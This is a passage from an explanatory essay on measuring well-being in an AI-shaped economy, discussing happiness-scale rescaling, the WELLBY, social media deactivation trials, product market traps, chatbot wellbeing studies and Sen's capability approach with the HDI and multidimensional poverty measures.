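Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed how general this problem is. They considered questions with a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and use the share of people giving each answer to estimate the curve's mean μ and variance σ². Suppose group A has the higher mean and group B the higher variance. If x is a person's happiness on the researcher's scale, the answers fit equally well with a true level of happiness of e^(cx) for any positive c, since this keeps everyone in the same order.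 The average of e^(cx) is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), so group B comes out ahead whenever

c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

If one group has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, transforming the scale with e^(cx) reverses their ranking when c is above 0.8, for example at c = 1. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, −e^(−cx) can reverse the ranking. Only exactly equal variances rule out this kind of reversal.

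A ranking could also hold without any assumption about the shape of the curves, but Bond and Lang judged the necessary conditions unlikely ever to be met, and rejected them when they tested nine prominent areas of happiness research. An earlier version of their paper included the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth does not make a country happier over time. Bond and Lang found that whether the paradox exists depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail. Fabian et al. (2024) note that this line of argument implies that most basic results about life satisfaction are unreliable. An AI boom that delighted some people and left others behind would widen the spread of satisfaction, which would make comparisons of averages especially vulnerable to this problem.

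A mathematically possible rescaling may not match how anyone answers a survey, so Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ran experiments on how people use these scales. They found that the steps between answers are nearly, but not exactly, equal. They then tested how more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 papers changed under mild departures from equal steps, and found that the direction of effects was very robust. They had earlier called statistical inference unreliable, but in a later version covering more than 40,000 estimates, they conclude that statistical significance is largely robust too.

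This is a good answer to the claim that life satisfaction data can't show whether something helps or harms. It is less reassuring about the WELLBY, because in both versions the relative sizes of effects change substantially when the steps are even slightly unequal. Pricing a WELLBY by income means comparing a policy's effect with the effect of money, so the price depends on the kind of ratio that Kaiser and Lepinteur find unreliable. A government can reasonably use life satisfaction to learn that unemployment is bad for people, but should be much less confident that preventing it is worth a particular sum.

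Even if the steps on a life satisfaction scale were equal, people might not value them equally. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 300 people recruited to match the British population by age, sex and party support. Participants rated five imaginary lives, from a thriving one to one of illness and loneliness, and chose between a guaranteed life and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. For most of them, a one-point improvement mattered more near the bottom of the scale than near the top. They disliked inequality across society even more than risk in their own lives, regardless of their politics.

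The WELLBY leaves all of this out, because 100,000 points are worth the same whether they go to miserable people or contented ones. HM Treasury defends a fixed value as transparent and easy to apply. Weights like those from Cooper and colleagues' experiment would make gains to miserable people count for more, but they would come from people's choices between gambles. Using them would bring back part of the preference standard, including its vulnerability to whatever shaped those choices.

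### When one person's 7 is another's 8

The Treasury's method also assumes that a point means the same for everybody. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for every respondent. If two people rate the same thing differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. A gap in reported satisfaction between the young and the old could therefore partly reflect differences in how they use the scale.

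Their correction gives each person a "shifter", for where the person centres the scale, and a "stretcher", for how widely the person spreads the answers. As a simplified example, suppose people usually rate two calibration items at 4 and 8, and one woman rates them at 5 and 7. Her ratings are two points apart instead of four, so her answers equal 3 plus half the usual rating. If she rates her own life at 7, that corresponds to an 8 from a typical respondent. A real correction also has to allow for careless answers, which makes it less precise.

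Some people use only a few of the eleven numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, helps predict who does this. Because earlier research did not account for this habit, it consistently underestimated how much extra income raises life satisfaction. If the study behind the Treasury's £16,000 made the same error, that figure is too high, because the calculation divides earnings by the effect of income.

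### Comparing one decade with another

Many differences in how people use a life-satisfaction scale matter less when an economist tracks a whole country over time, as long as each person keeps using the scale in the same way. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes long-standing doubts about whether people do this. These doubts are more serious in an economy where AI is changing what people expect from life.

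Suppose a man rates his life at 7, lowers the rating to 5 after losing much of his hearing, and rates it at 7 again three years later. He may have adapted, so that his life now satisfies him as much as it did before. Or he may have changed what he means by 7, perhaps because he now compares himself with other people who have lost their hearing. The survey records a 7 in both cases, but if life satisfaction is the standard, only adaptation is a real recovery, and a change of meaning is a measurement error.

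Adaptation is common but far from universal. The research that HM Treasury reviews suggests that people get used to promotions and to extra income beyond their basic needs, and that getting married raises their satisfaction only briefly. But people who lose their jobs stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work. People also don't seem to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions, and they generally adapt little to things that regularly draw their attention. Life satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of what people gain from better and cheaper AI products, if the novelty wears off, but a fairly good measure of the harm from mass unemployment.

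Adaptation also raises Sen's worry about deprived people who have learned to expect little, because this standard counts their 7s the same as anyone else's. Higher expectations can also lower scores. People whose incomes stay the same tend to become less satisfied when other people's incomes rise. An AI-curated feed full of richer and more successful people could lower its users' scores even if nothing else in their lives changed, and a feed full of people in trouble could raise them. Life satisfaction, like momentary feeling, does better than the preference standard on the first test, independence from AI-shaped wants, but it doesn't pass, because a company could raise the score by lowering what people expect.

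One possible check is to ask people how satisfied they were with their lives a year ago, a question included in the OECD's longer set. Suppose the average was 7.0 last year and is 7.1 now. If people now recall last year as a 7.1, they see no improvement, which suggests that their use of the scale has shifted. If they recall it as a 7.0, they think their lives have got better. The check relies on people's memories, which they may adjust to fit how they feel today. Repeating the same calibration questions every year would probably work better, but it can't correct old surveys that didn't include them.

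Ordinary events can also make a comparison misleading. In September 2026, the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* reported that a smaller share of people had low life satisfaction than five years earlier, and that real GDP per head had risen. Over the same period, people's ratings of their own health fell, and the share of young people not in education, work or training rose. The ONS cautions that the starting point includes months of the coronavirus pandemic. The fall in low satisfaction may mostly reflect how bad that period was.

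### AI at work and workers' satisfaction

Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, avoid some of these problems. A researcher can compare each person with their earlier self, so it matters less that some people always give high numbers. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used German panel data from 2000 to 2020 to study workers whose occupations exposed them to AI.

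They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among exposed workers with the change among other workers. In an invented example, average satisfaction rises from 7.2 to 7.3 among exposed workers and from 7.0 to 7.2 among the rest. The estimated effect of exposure is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, even though the exposed workers became more satisfied. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. In a 2023 working paper using the same survey, Giuntella and colleagues found no evidence that the groups had been diverging before AI became widely available.

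The 2025 article reports no sizeable negative effect on workers' well-being or mental health. If anything, exposed workers became healthier and more satisfied with their health, possibly because their jobs became less physically demanding. In the working paper, however, Giuntella and colleagues reported that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about job security and their finances, but found no significant effect on mental health, anxiety or depression. The two versions cover the same country and years, so the difference between their results is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

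A small effect on each worker can still add up to a large sum in an appraisal. A fall of 0.05 points in life satisfaction would be hard to detect in most surveys, but across a million workers it would mean a loss of 50,000 WELLBYs a year, or £650 million at the Treasury's price.

The design also limits what the German results can show about a whole economy. Subtracting the change among less exposed workers usefully removes any general shift in how Germans use the scale, but it also removes any effect that AI had on everyone, whether through prices, entertainment or the people they compare themselves with. The data end in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT's release, so they cover workers' experience of earlier kinds of AI and almost nothing of later chatbots and agents.

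## Do people's choices and their well-being disagree about digital and AI products?

An economist can measure the value of a free app by asking people how much money they would need to give it up for a month. A psychologist can evaluate the same app by paying some of them to give it up and measuring how they feel. In the largest experiments on social media, people who demanded money to leave felt slightly better once they had left, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people choose what makes them feel better.

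Willingness to accept, the counterpart of willingness to pay, is the smallest payment someone would take to go without a product. Economists rely on it for Facebook, TikTok and free chatbots because these products have no price from which to infer what users think they are worth.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured both choices and well-being in the same people. They asked American Facebook users how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100. After four weeks, those who left had well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed, but they knew less about the news. Once free to return, they used Facebook less than the others did and wanted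 less money to leave it again.

Two of the same economists later joined academics and Meta employees in a much larger trial, before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent received $150 for staying off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so both groups believed they were taking part in a study about quitting. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away.

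Afterwards the participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index combining the three, people who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 61 outcomes the team tested. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

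These effects are small. Seven earlier trials averaged 0.11, and psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy average 0.27. But an effect that few people would notice can still be large compared with the payments. As a rough illustration, suppose life satisfaction had also risen by 0.060 standard deviations, and that one standard deviation is 2 points. Five weeks at 0.12 points higher comes to 0.12 × 5/52, or about 0.0115 WELLBYs, which is worth £150 at the Treasury's price. The leavers received an extra $125 for those five weeks. An analyst using well-being would therefore record a gain from leaving, while one using the payments might record a loss of about the same size.

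The trial's sample is a serious weakness for this purpose. Less than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and the team accepted only those who would leave for $25 a week. This excluded the people who valued the platforms most, who might have felt worse after leaving. Those who left also received $125 more than the comparison group, which may have slightly improved their mood.

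Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of it. The trial therefore doesn't compare social media with a life offline. The Instagram result mostly compares Instagram with its rivals, and is little evidence of what would happen if people spent less time on their phones.

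### The collective trap

In both trials, people left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked what would change if everyone left together. They surveyed American college students in summer 2023 about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

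The students had a reason to answer honestly. Each stated the payments they would accept to give up the account, and a computer separately generated an offer. A selected student would give up the account for the computer's offer if it was above their minimum, and otherwise would keep the account and get nothing. Overstating their minimum couldn't raise the payment but could lose them a deal they would have liked.

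The researchers asked students for three valuations. The first was the payment a student would need to quit while everyone else carried on. The second was the payment they would need to quit after every other participating student at the university had also received an offer to quit. The third was the amount they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own. The table gives the averages among users.

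| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed after others have had an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok or Instagram user would want to be paid to leave the platform on their own, but would pay to have everyone leave. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay something to have everyone leave.

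A little notation explains how both answers can be sincere. Let X be the share of other students who use the app. Write u(1, X) for how well off a student is when she uses it too, and u(0, X) for how well off she is when she stays away. Both are in dollars, and zero stands for a world in which nobody uses it. The app is free, so

payment needed to quit alone = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value to her of the app's existence = u(1, X)

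For the average TikTok user, the first quantity is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −$79. She would be best off if TikTok didn't exist. Since it does, she uses it, because using it leaves her $24 worse off and being the only person without it would leave her $79 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

In this story, she ranks the three situations in the same order throughout, and she isn't addicted, misinformed or short of self-control. Her decision to keep the app reveals only how she ranks the two situations she can bring about alone. Economists who treat the $55 as her benefit from TikTok are using the wrong baseline, because they compare her life with the app to a life in which only she lacks it. The first welfare theorem assumes that trades have no side effects on outsiders, but here each new user makes staying away more unpleasant for everyone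 else.

The preference standard can accommodate this result, since the $24 also reflects a preference. But the result undermines the practice of inferring preferences from individual choices. An economist who wants to keep the standard has to ask people about options that no market offers, and loses much of the convenience of using sales data.

The $24 is harder to interpret. Some students may disapprove of TikTok, or dislike seeing their friends stare at their phones, and be willing to pay to stop it even though it doesn't harm them personally. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps, and people valued them positively even when asked about everyone losing them, so the negative answers about TikTok are unlikely to come from the way the questions were asked. Disapproval could still explain those answers, because few people disapprove of navigation apps.

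The students' stated reasons support the trap explanation. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, compared with the 60 per cent who would pay for a four-week shutdown. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes, more than the 46 per cent who would pay. The direct question concerns a permanent change and involves no money, so the answers needn't match, but the gaps suggest that the exact percentages are unreliable.

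The sample is also selective, because more than half of the Instagram users who started the survey declined to join the deactivation study. Among those who declined, 39 per cent would prefer a world without Instagram, so the average for all students is probably less negative than the table suggests. But the collective question covered only participating students at one university, and people who thought the mass deactivation more likely were willing to pay more for it. The experiment may therefore understate what they would pay to remove a platform altogether.

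The trap doesn't fit easily with the deactivation trials. If being the only one off the platform costs a student $79, people who leave alone ought to feel worse, but people who left Facebook and Instagram felt slightly better. This may be because students on TikTok in 2023 had more to miss than adults on Facebook in 2020. Or people may overestimate how much missing out will bother them. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the loss from staying away could come from misperception rather than real exclusion.

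The best evidence on how people feel when their whole group gains a platform comes from Facebook's early history. Facebook opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues report that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly 40 per cent more than their own estimate of Facebook's effect. This result is in the direction the trap predicts, but Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users.

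AI products could create the same kind of trap. If every applicant for a job uses a chatbot to polish the cover letter, anyone who doesn't will look careless. Each applicant would then pay for the chatbot, and its maker would record strong demand, even though the applicants might all prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that firms can profit from making life worse for people without their product, and a firm that sells AI assistants to both applicants and employers would have many chances to do so. The three questions they asked about TikTok would work equally well for a chatbot.

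### Four weeks with a chatbot

A person can enjoy a chatbot without any friends using it, which isn't true of a social network. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups combined three ways of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever participants liked). All of them used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

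The trial measured participants' loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. It didn't measure what they would pay to keep it. Time spent with the chatbot is the closest measure of choice, but it is weak evidence of what participants preferred. They received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion paper by Phang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, less than the researchers had asked for.

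People used the engaging voice longest, for 6.16 minutes a day. At typical levels of use, its users were also slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text users, so the version people used most seemed to be better for them. The difference in loneliness was about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. But Fang and colleagues adjusted this comparison for time spent, which was itself affected by the type of chatbot. If the engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for longer, the adjustment leaves out part of that harm.

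The difference between wanting a chatbot and being better off with it was clearer when participants were compared by conversation topic. Those who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Companies would reach opposite conclusions about which conversations to encourage depending on whether they tracked only loneliness or only dependence.

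People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the trial did not assign people to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events such as a bad week mid-month. When Allcott and colleagues tried similar comparisons on their social media data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

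The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, as did socialising, and either change could reflect holidays or the season. So the trial can compare chatbots but can't show whether having one is good for people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. This is compatible with their own results because a conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

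Kirk and colleagues came closer to separating what people want from what benefits them in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the chatbot more relationship-seeking, and multiplying it by a negative number made the chatbot more distant. They randomly assigned people to different steering strengths, to emotional or political conversations, and to a personalised or an ordinary chatbot, and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions.

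This design deals with the problem of heavy users because people were randomly assigned to chatbots that were more or less relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues report that the appeal of the more relationship-seeking chatbots faded with repeated use, while signs of attachment to them grew. They also found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after a month. This combination is close to what Galbraith had in mind with his demons.

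The trial doesn't prove that such chatbots do harm. It found no average benefit, but a minority, such as people with nobody else to talk to, could still have benefited. The participants also followed a schedule the researchers set, so the trial can't show how much they would have talked to the chatbot if left alone.

### Why choose something that doesn't make you happier?

A woman might ask for $100 to leave Facebook for a month, take the money, and feel a little better while off the site. She may have wrongly expected to be bored and lonely. She may have expected to feel better but found it hard to stop. Or she may care about something other than how she feels. Which explanation is right matters a lot for the preference standard, because her choice is a good guide to what is good for her only in the last case.

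Researchers can test for mistaken forecasts by asking users to write down how they expect to feel and comparing that with how they later feel. Researchers can also tell another group the results of earlier trials without asking anyone to leave. If bad forecasts cause the gap between choices and well-being, people who believe the results should immediately ask for less money to leave.

If people keep using an app out of habit, information alone should hardly change the price, just as a smoker who learns that quitting would make him happier still wants a cigarette. A month away should lower the price because the urge weakens, and going back to daily use should raise it again. Someone who knows she has a habit might also pay for software that locks her out of the app, which would make no sense if she were only wrong about how she would feel without it.

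After four weeks off Facebook, people in the 2018 trial asked for less money to stay off it. The trial can't show whether this was because they had learned what life without Facebook is like or because they had lost the habit of using it, since a month away does both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that got only the information, and would have to keep asking people for their price long after they returned to Facebook.

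When a product itself creates the desire for it, the best evidence comes from randomly varying how much of it people get, as Kirk and colleagues did. If more exposure makes people want a product more but enjoy it less, it is hard to explain this as people mispredicting their enjoyment, since daily users have many chances to learn how the product makes them feel.

The remaining possibility is that she is making no mistake. She may want to follow the news or hear from a sister abroad, and think this worth a slightly worse mood. The 2018 trial gives this some support, since people who left Facebook knew less about current events, which a happiness survey would not measure. It would be further evidence if she still asked a high price to stay off Facebook after a month away, even after seeing her own mood scores.

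Her explanation isn't enough by itself, because someone who uses Facebook out of habit can also say she stays for the news. A better test would offer her the news and contact with her sister in another form, such as a daily email and a weekly call. If she would then give up Facebook for almost nothing, those two goals probably explain most of her original price. If she still wants $100, something else is keeping her there. The same test would work for someone who says she keeps an AI companion for advice, by offering her an equally good adviser that doesn't try to be her friend.

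## Can an economy be judged by what people are able to do and be?

Amartya Sen's capability approach judges people's situations by what they are able to do. One woman might stay on Facebook because she has no other way to keep up with a sister abroad, while another could easily phone her sister but likes Facebook better. The approach treats their situations as different even if they use the site equally often and give the same answers about their moods and lives.

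The approach began when Sen (1979) asked, in *Equality of What?*, what a fair society should try to equalise. He tested the leading answers against the case of a man with a physical disability who gets half as much utility from any given income as his neighbour does. Someone who wants to maximise total utility will therefore give the disabled man less money. For example, if an income of y gives him √y units of utility and gives the neighbour 2√y, and they have 100 to share, total utility is largest when he gets 20 and the neighbour gets 80.

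The philosopher John Rawls proposed using primary goods instead, which are things any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities and income. The disabled man gets nothing extra on this view either, since he has the same goods as everyone else. Equalising total utility does give him more, but only as long as he is unhappy. Sen imagined that the man is as happy as anyone because he has a jolly disposition or expects little of life. He then has no claim to extra help on any of these views, although he still can't get about.

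Sen concluded that they all leave out whether a person can do certain basic things, such as move around, eat properly, find clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. He called these basic capabilities.

### From goods to options

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed or having a job. A capability set contains every combination of functionings the person could achieve. Conversion factors determine how much someone can do with a given resource. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, gives the example of two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom can't ride far because of a disability.

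Conversion factors can be personal, social or environmental (Ratti and Graves, 2025, *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*). Reading skill is a personal factor, discrimination a social one, and climate an environmental one. A bicycle greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands but is much less useful in a desert.

Sen put this into notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), which the economist Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, restates. Let xᵢ be the goods that person i has, and c(xᵢ) the characteristics of those goods, which are the same for everybody. Let fᵢ be one way in which this person can use them. The functionings that result are

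bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

The person can choose from a set Fᵢ of ways to use things and a set Xᵢ of goods within reach. The capability set contains everything they could achieve by combining the two:

Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ and xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ }

In an invented example, two women have free access to the same AI tutor, which teaches accounting in English, and both have elderly fathers. One reads English fluently and has a brother who helps at home, so she could qualify as an accountant and look after her father. The other reads English slowly and has no help, so she could do either but not both. If both women look after their fathers and don't qualify, their functionings are the same, but only the first had the option of doing both.

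The standard example in the literature compares fasting with starving. A rich person who fasts for religious reasons and a poor person who can't afford food may be equally undernourished. They would score the same on a survey of nutrition, but only the rich person could have eaten.

Economists who use the preference standard usually ignore options that people don't take. Sen points out that in ordinary consumer theory, someone who loses every option except the one they would have chosen anyway counts as exactly as well off as before. An AI shopping assistant that correctly predicts what its user would pick and hides everything else might come close to this case. The user loses nothing by the preference standard, but her capability set shrinks.

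Schokkaert describes a difficulty that the economist Kaushik Basu raised with this definition. What one person can achieve often depends on what other people choose. For example, whether a student can delete TikTok and still have a social life depends on how many of her friends stay on it. An economist therefore cannot list a student's options without knowing what the other students will do.

### Why contentment doesn't raise the score

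Sen had two objections to measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desire. He called the first physical-condition neglect, which includes the problem of adaptive preferences. He called the second valuation neglect, because judging what is worthwhile in a life takes reflection, and a person can be happy or want something without having reflected.

The capability set avoids the first complaint because the definition of Qᵢ doesn't include wants or moods. An AI system can't improve the score just by making people content with less, or by creating a want and then satisfying it. Parfit's addict fulfills thousands of desires but gains no new ability, and he loses the ability to spend a day comfortably without the drug. Happiness still counts, because Sen treats being happy as one functioning among many.

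Nussbaum (2014) argues that when a society gives people real capabilities, it motivates them and prevents "pessimistic adaptive preferences" from forming. If she is right, widening people's options would also improve the evidence that their wants provide.

The second complaint is harder to deal with. Qᵢ is only a set of possibilities, and an economist needs to know which of them matter, so somebody has to reflect on that question.

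### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen has always declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he holds that no list is complete because every list should stay open to revision. He wants each society to settle its own list through public discussion. Schokkaert quotes his example of India, where in 1947 it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health rather than on whether everyone could communicate across the country. Once the internet had spread, Sen thought that access to it was part of an important capability for all Indians.

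Martha Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that capabilities can support a theory of justice only if someone specifies which ones to protect. She lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her view, a government must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each.

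Sen and Nussbaum disagree partly because they want to use the approach for different purposes. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says her aim is to work out what a government owes its citizens, and she deliberately avoids a comprehensive assessment of the quality of life, even for comparing societies. Sen mainly wants to make comparisons, which is closer to judging an economy. But an economist comparing 2025 with 2035 needs a list that stays the same for ten years, as Nussbaum's would.

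The capability that an AI-shaped economy threatens most directly is practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and think critically about how to plan for it. A firm that manufactures preferences interferes with that ability. An assistant that makes all its user's plans could also weaken it, even if the plans are good, though one that explains the alternatives might strengthen it.

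Control over one's environment, one of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, is both political and material. The political side is being able to take part in the decisions that govern one's life. The material side includes being able to hold property and to look for work on the same terms as other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could erode both, and a generous basic income would replace only some of what people lost. Nussbaum allows no trade-offs between the ten capabilities, so on her view a higher income could not make up for losing political influence.

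Turning to AI companions could affect people's capability for affiliation, which means living with other people and caring about them. AI tutors could extend the capability for senses, imagination and thought to people who live far from a good school, or could leave students with less practice in thinking for themselves.

Both ways of choosing a list have problems. Schokkaert observes that people readily agree on abstract items like Nussbaum's but disagree once they apply them to particular cases. Ratti and Graves add that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's threshold lies. Public discussion can bring back the influence of wants shaped by people's circumstances, as Robeyns warned.

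David Clark interviewed poor South Africans and found that most people would probably endorse most, but not all, of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum propose. Many also considered Coca-Cola very important, as a superior product from the rich world that helped them to relax and socialise. Galbraith would have attributed this to advertising. But relaxing with friends is a functioning, and an outsider who struck the drink off a list of what matters might take away something that helps people achieve it.

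### The Human Development Index

The best-known measure inspired by the approach is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates for almost every country. It combines three scores from 0 to 1:

- Health depends on life expectancy at birth, from 20 years (a score of 0) to 85 years (a score of 1).
- Education averages two figures: the years of schooling a child can expect, out of 18, and the years that adults have completed, out of 15.
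- Income depends on the logarithm of national income per head, from $100 to $75,000.

The HDI is the geometric mean of these scores:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country that scores 0.9 for health, 0.8 for education and 0.9 for income has a Human Development Index (HDI) of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(1/3) = 0.648^(1/3), or about 0.865. If its income score rises to 1.0 while its education score falls to 0.72, the product is still 0.9 × 0.72 × 1.0 = 0.648, so the HDI doesn't change.

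This is a large change in people's lives. Income per head has risen from about $38,700 to $75,000, while adults' schooling might have fallen from 12 years to 10.8 and children's expected schooling from 14.4 years to about 13. UNDP adopted the geometric mean in 2010 partly to make a shortfall in one area harder to offset with gains in another. Under the simple average it used before, the same change would have raised the index from 0.867 to 0.873. Choosing how much weight to give each dimension is a problem for every standard that has more than one.

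The HDI measures achieved functionings (life expectancy and years of schooling) and a resource (income), not capability. It would also miss much of what AI might change. If students had chatbots do their coursework, they would learn less but spend as many years in school. Income per head rises even if a few owners of AI companies receive all of the increase, which is why UNDP publishes a separate version adjusted for inequality. The income score stops rising at $75,000 per head, so an AI boom in a country above that level would affect the HDI only through health or schooling.

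### Counting what each person lacks

National averages can't show whether the same people lack several things at once. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that starts with individuals:

1. Choose some indicators, and for each one set a level below which a person counts as deprived.
2. Give the indicators weights that add up to 1. A person's score is the total weight of the things they lack.
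3. Count people as poor if their score reaches a second cutoff.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor (H) by the average score among the poor (A).

In the invented example below, five people are assessed on four equally weighted indicators: schooling, health, company, and a say in decisions that affect them. The poverty cutoff is 0.5.

| Person | Lacks | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Nothing | 0 | No |
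| Person 2 | Company | 0.25 | No |
| Person 3 | Schooling, a say | 0.5 | Yes |
| Person 4 | Schooling, health, a say | 0.75 | Yes |
| Person 5 | Nothing | 0 | No |

Two of the five are poor, so H is 0.4. Their average score, A, is (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625, and the poverty measure is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25.

If person 4 then loses touch with her last friends, her score rises to 1. H stays at 0.4, but A rises to 0.75, which raises the measure to 0.30. An ordinary poverty rate would not change, because she was already poor. Improvements in the lives of persons 1 and 5 could not offset this increase, whereas in the HDI they could offset her loss. A weakness of the method is that person 2's loneliness doesn't count unless she also lacks something else.

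Whether the method measures capability depends on the indicators. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which covers developing countries, uses indicators such as child deaths, years of schooling and whether a household has electricity, which are achieved functionings and resources. An analyst with the right survey data could instead use a capability indicator, such as whether a person could see friends if she wanted to, without changing the arithmetic.

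### Asking people what they can do

Health economists in Britain developed a short questionnaire called ICECAP-A to measure capability directly when evaluating health and social care for adults. It covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Respondents pick one of four statements for each. The statements for attachment range from being able to have a lot of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any. Researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), using weights from a survey of the British public.

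ICECAP-A comes closer to measuring capability than the HDI or the poverty index, but it records what people believe they can do, and those beliefs can adapt. Suppose a man has spoken to almost nobody except an AI companion for two years. He may say he can have a lot of friendship because he counts the companion as a friend, or because he assumes his old friends would still welcome him. Ratti and Graves note that technology can change what people take a capability to be, citing social media's influence on ideas about personal relationships. A country's ICECAP-A scores for attachment could therefore rise because "friendship" had come to mean something easier to get.

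### How UNDP applied the approach to AI

UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, is devoted to AI and starts from a slowdown in the Human Development Index (HDI). The world had recently been on course to reach the "very high" category, an HDI of at least 0.8, by about 2030, but UNDP now projected a delay of decades. It expected the global HDI for 2024 to show the smallest increase since its records began 35 years earlier, and found that the gap between countries with very high and low HDIs had widened for four years.

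UNDP also commissioned a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, conducted mostly by telephone between November 2024 and January 2025. About a fifth of respondents were already using AI. About two thirds of those in countries with low, medium or high HDIs expected to use it in education, health and work within a year, compared with 46 per cent in countries with very high HDIs. Sixty-one per cent of respondents expected AI to augment their own work, 51 per cent expected AI to automate it, and nearly four in ten expected both.

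In the survey question closest to capability, respondents said how much control they had over their lives and how much they expected to have in five years' time, as AI became more integrated into everyday life. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did. UNDP presents this as an effect of AI, but an 80-year-old has other reasons to expect less control at 85. Asking a second group the same question without mentioning AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from these other reasons.

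These figures describe what people expected when few had used AI agents. They help show people's hopes and fears, but give little evidence of what AI has enabled anyone to do.

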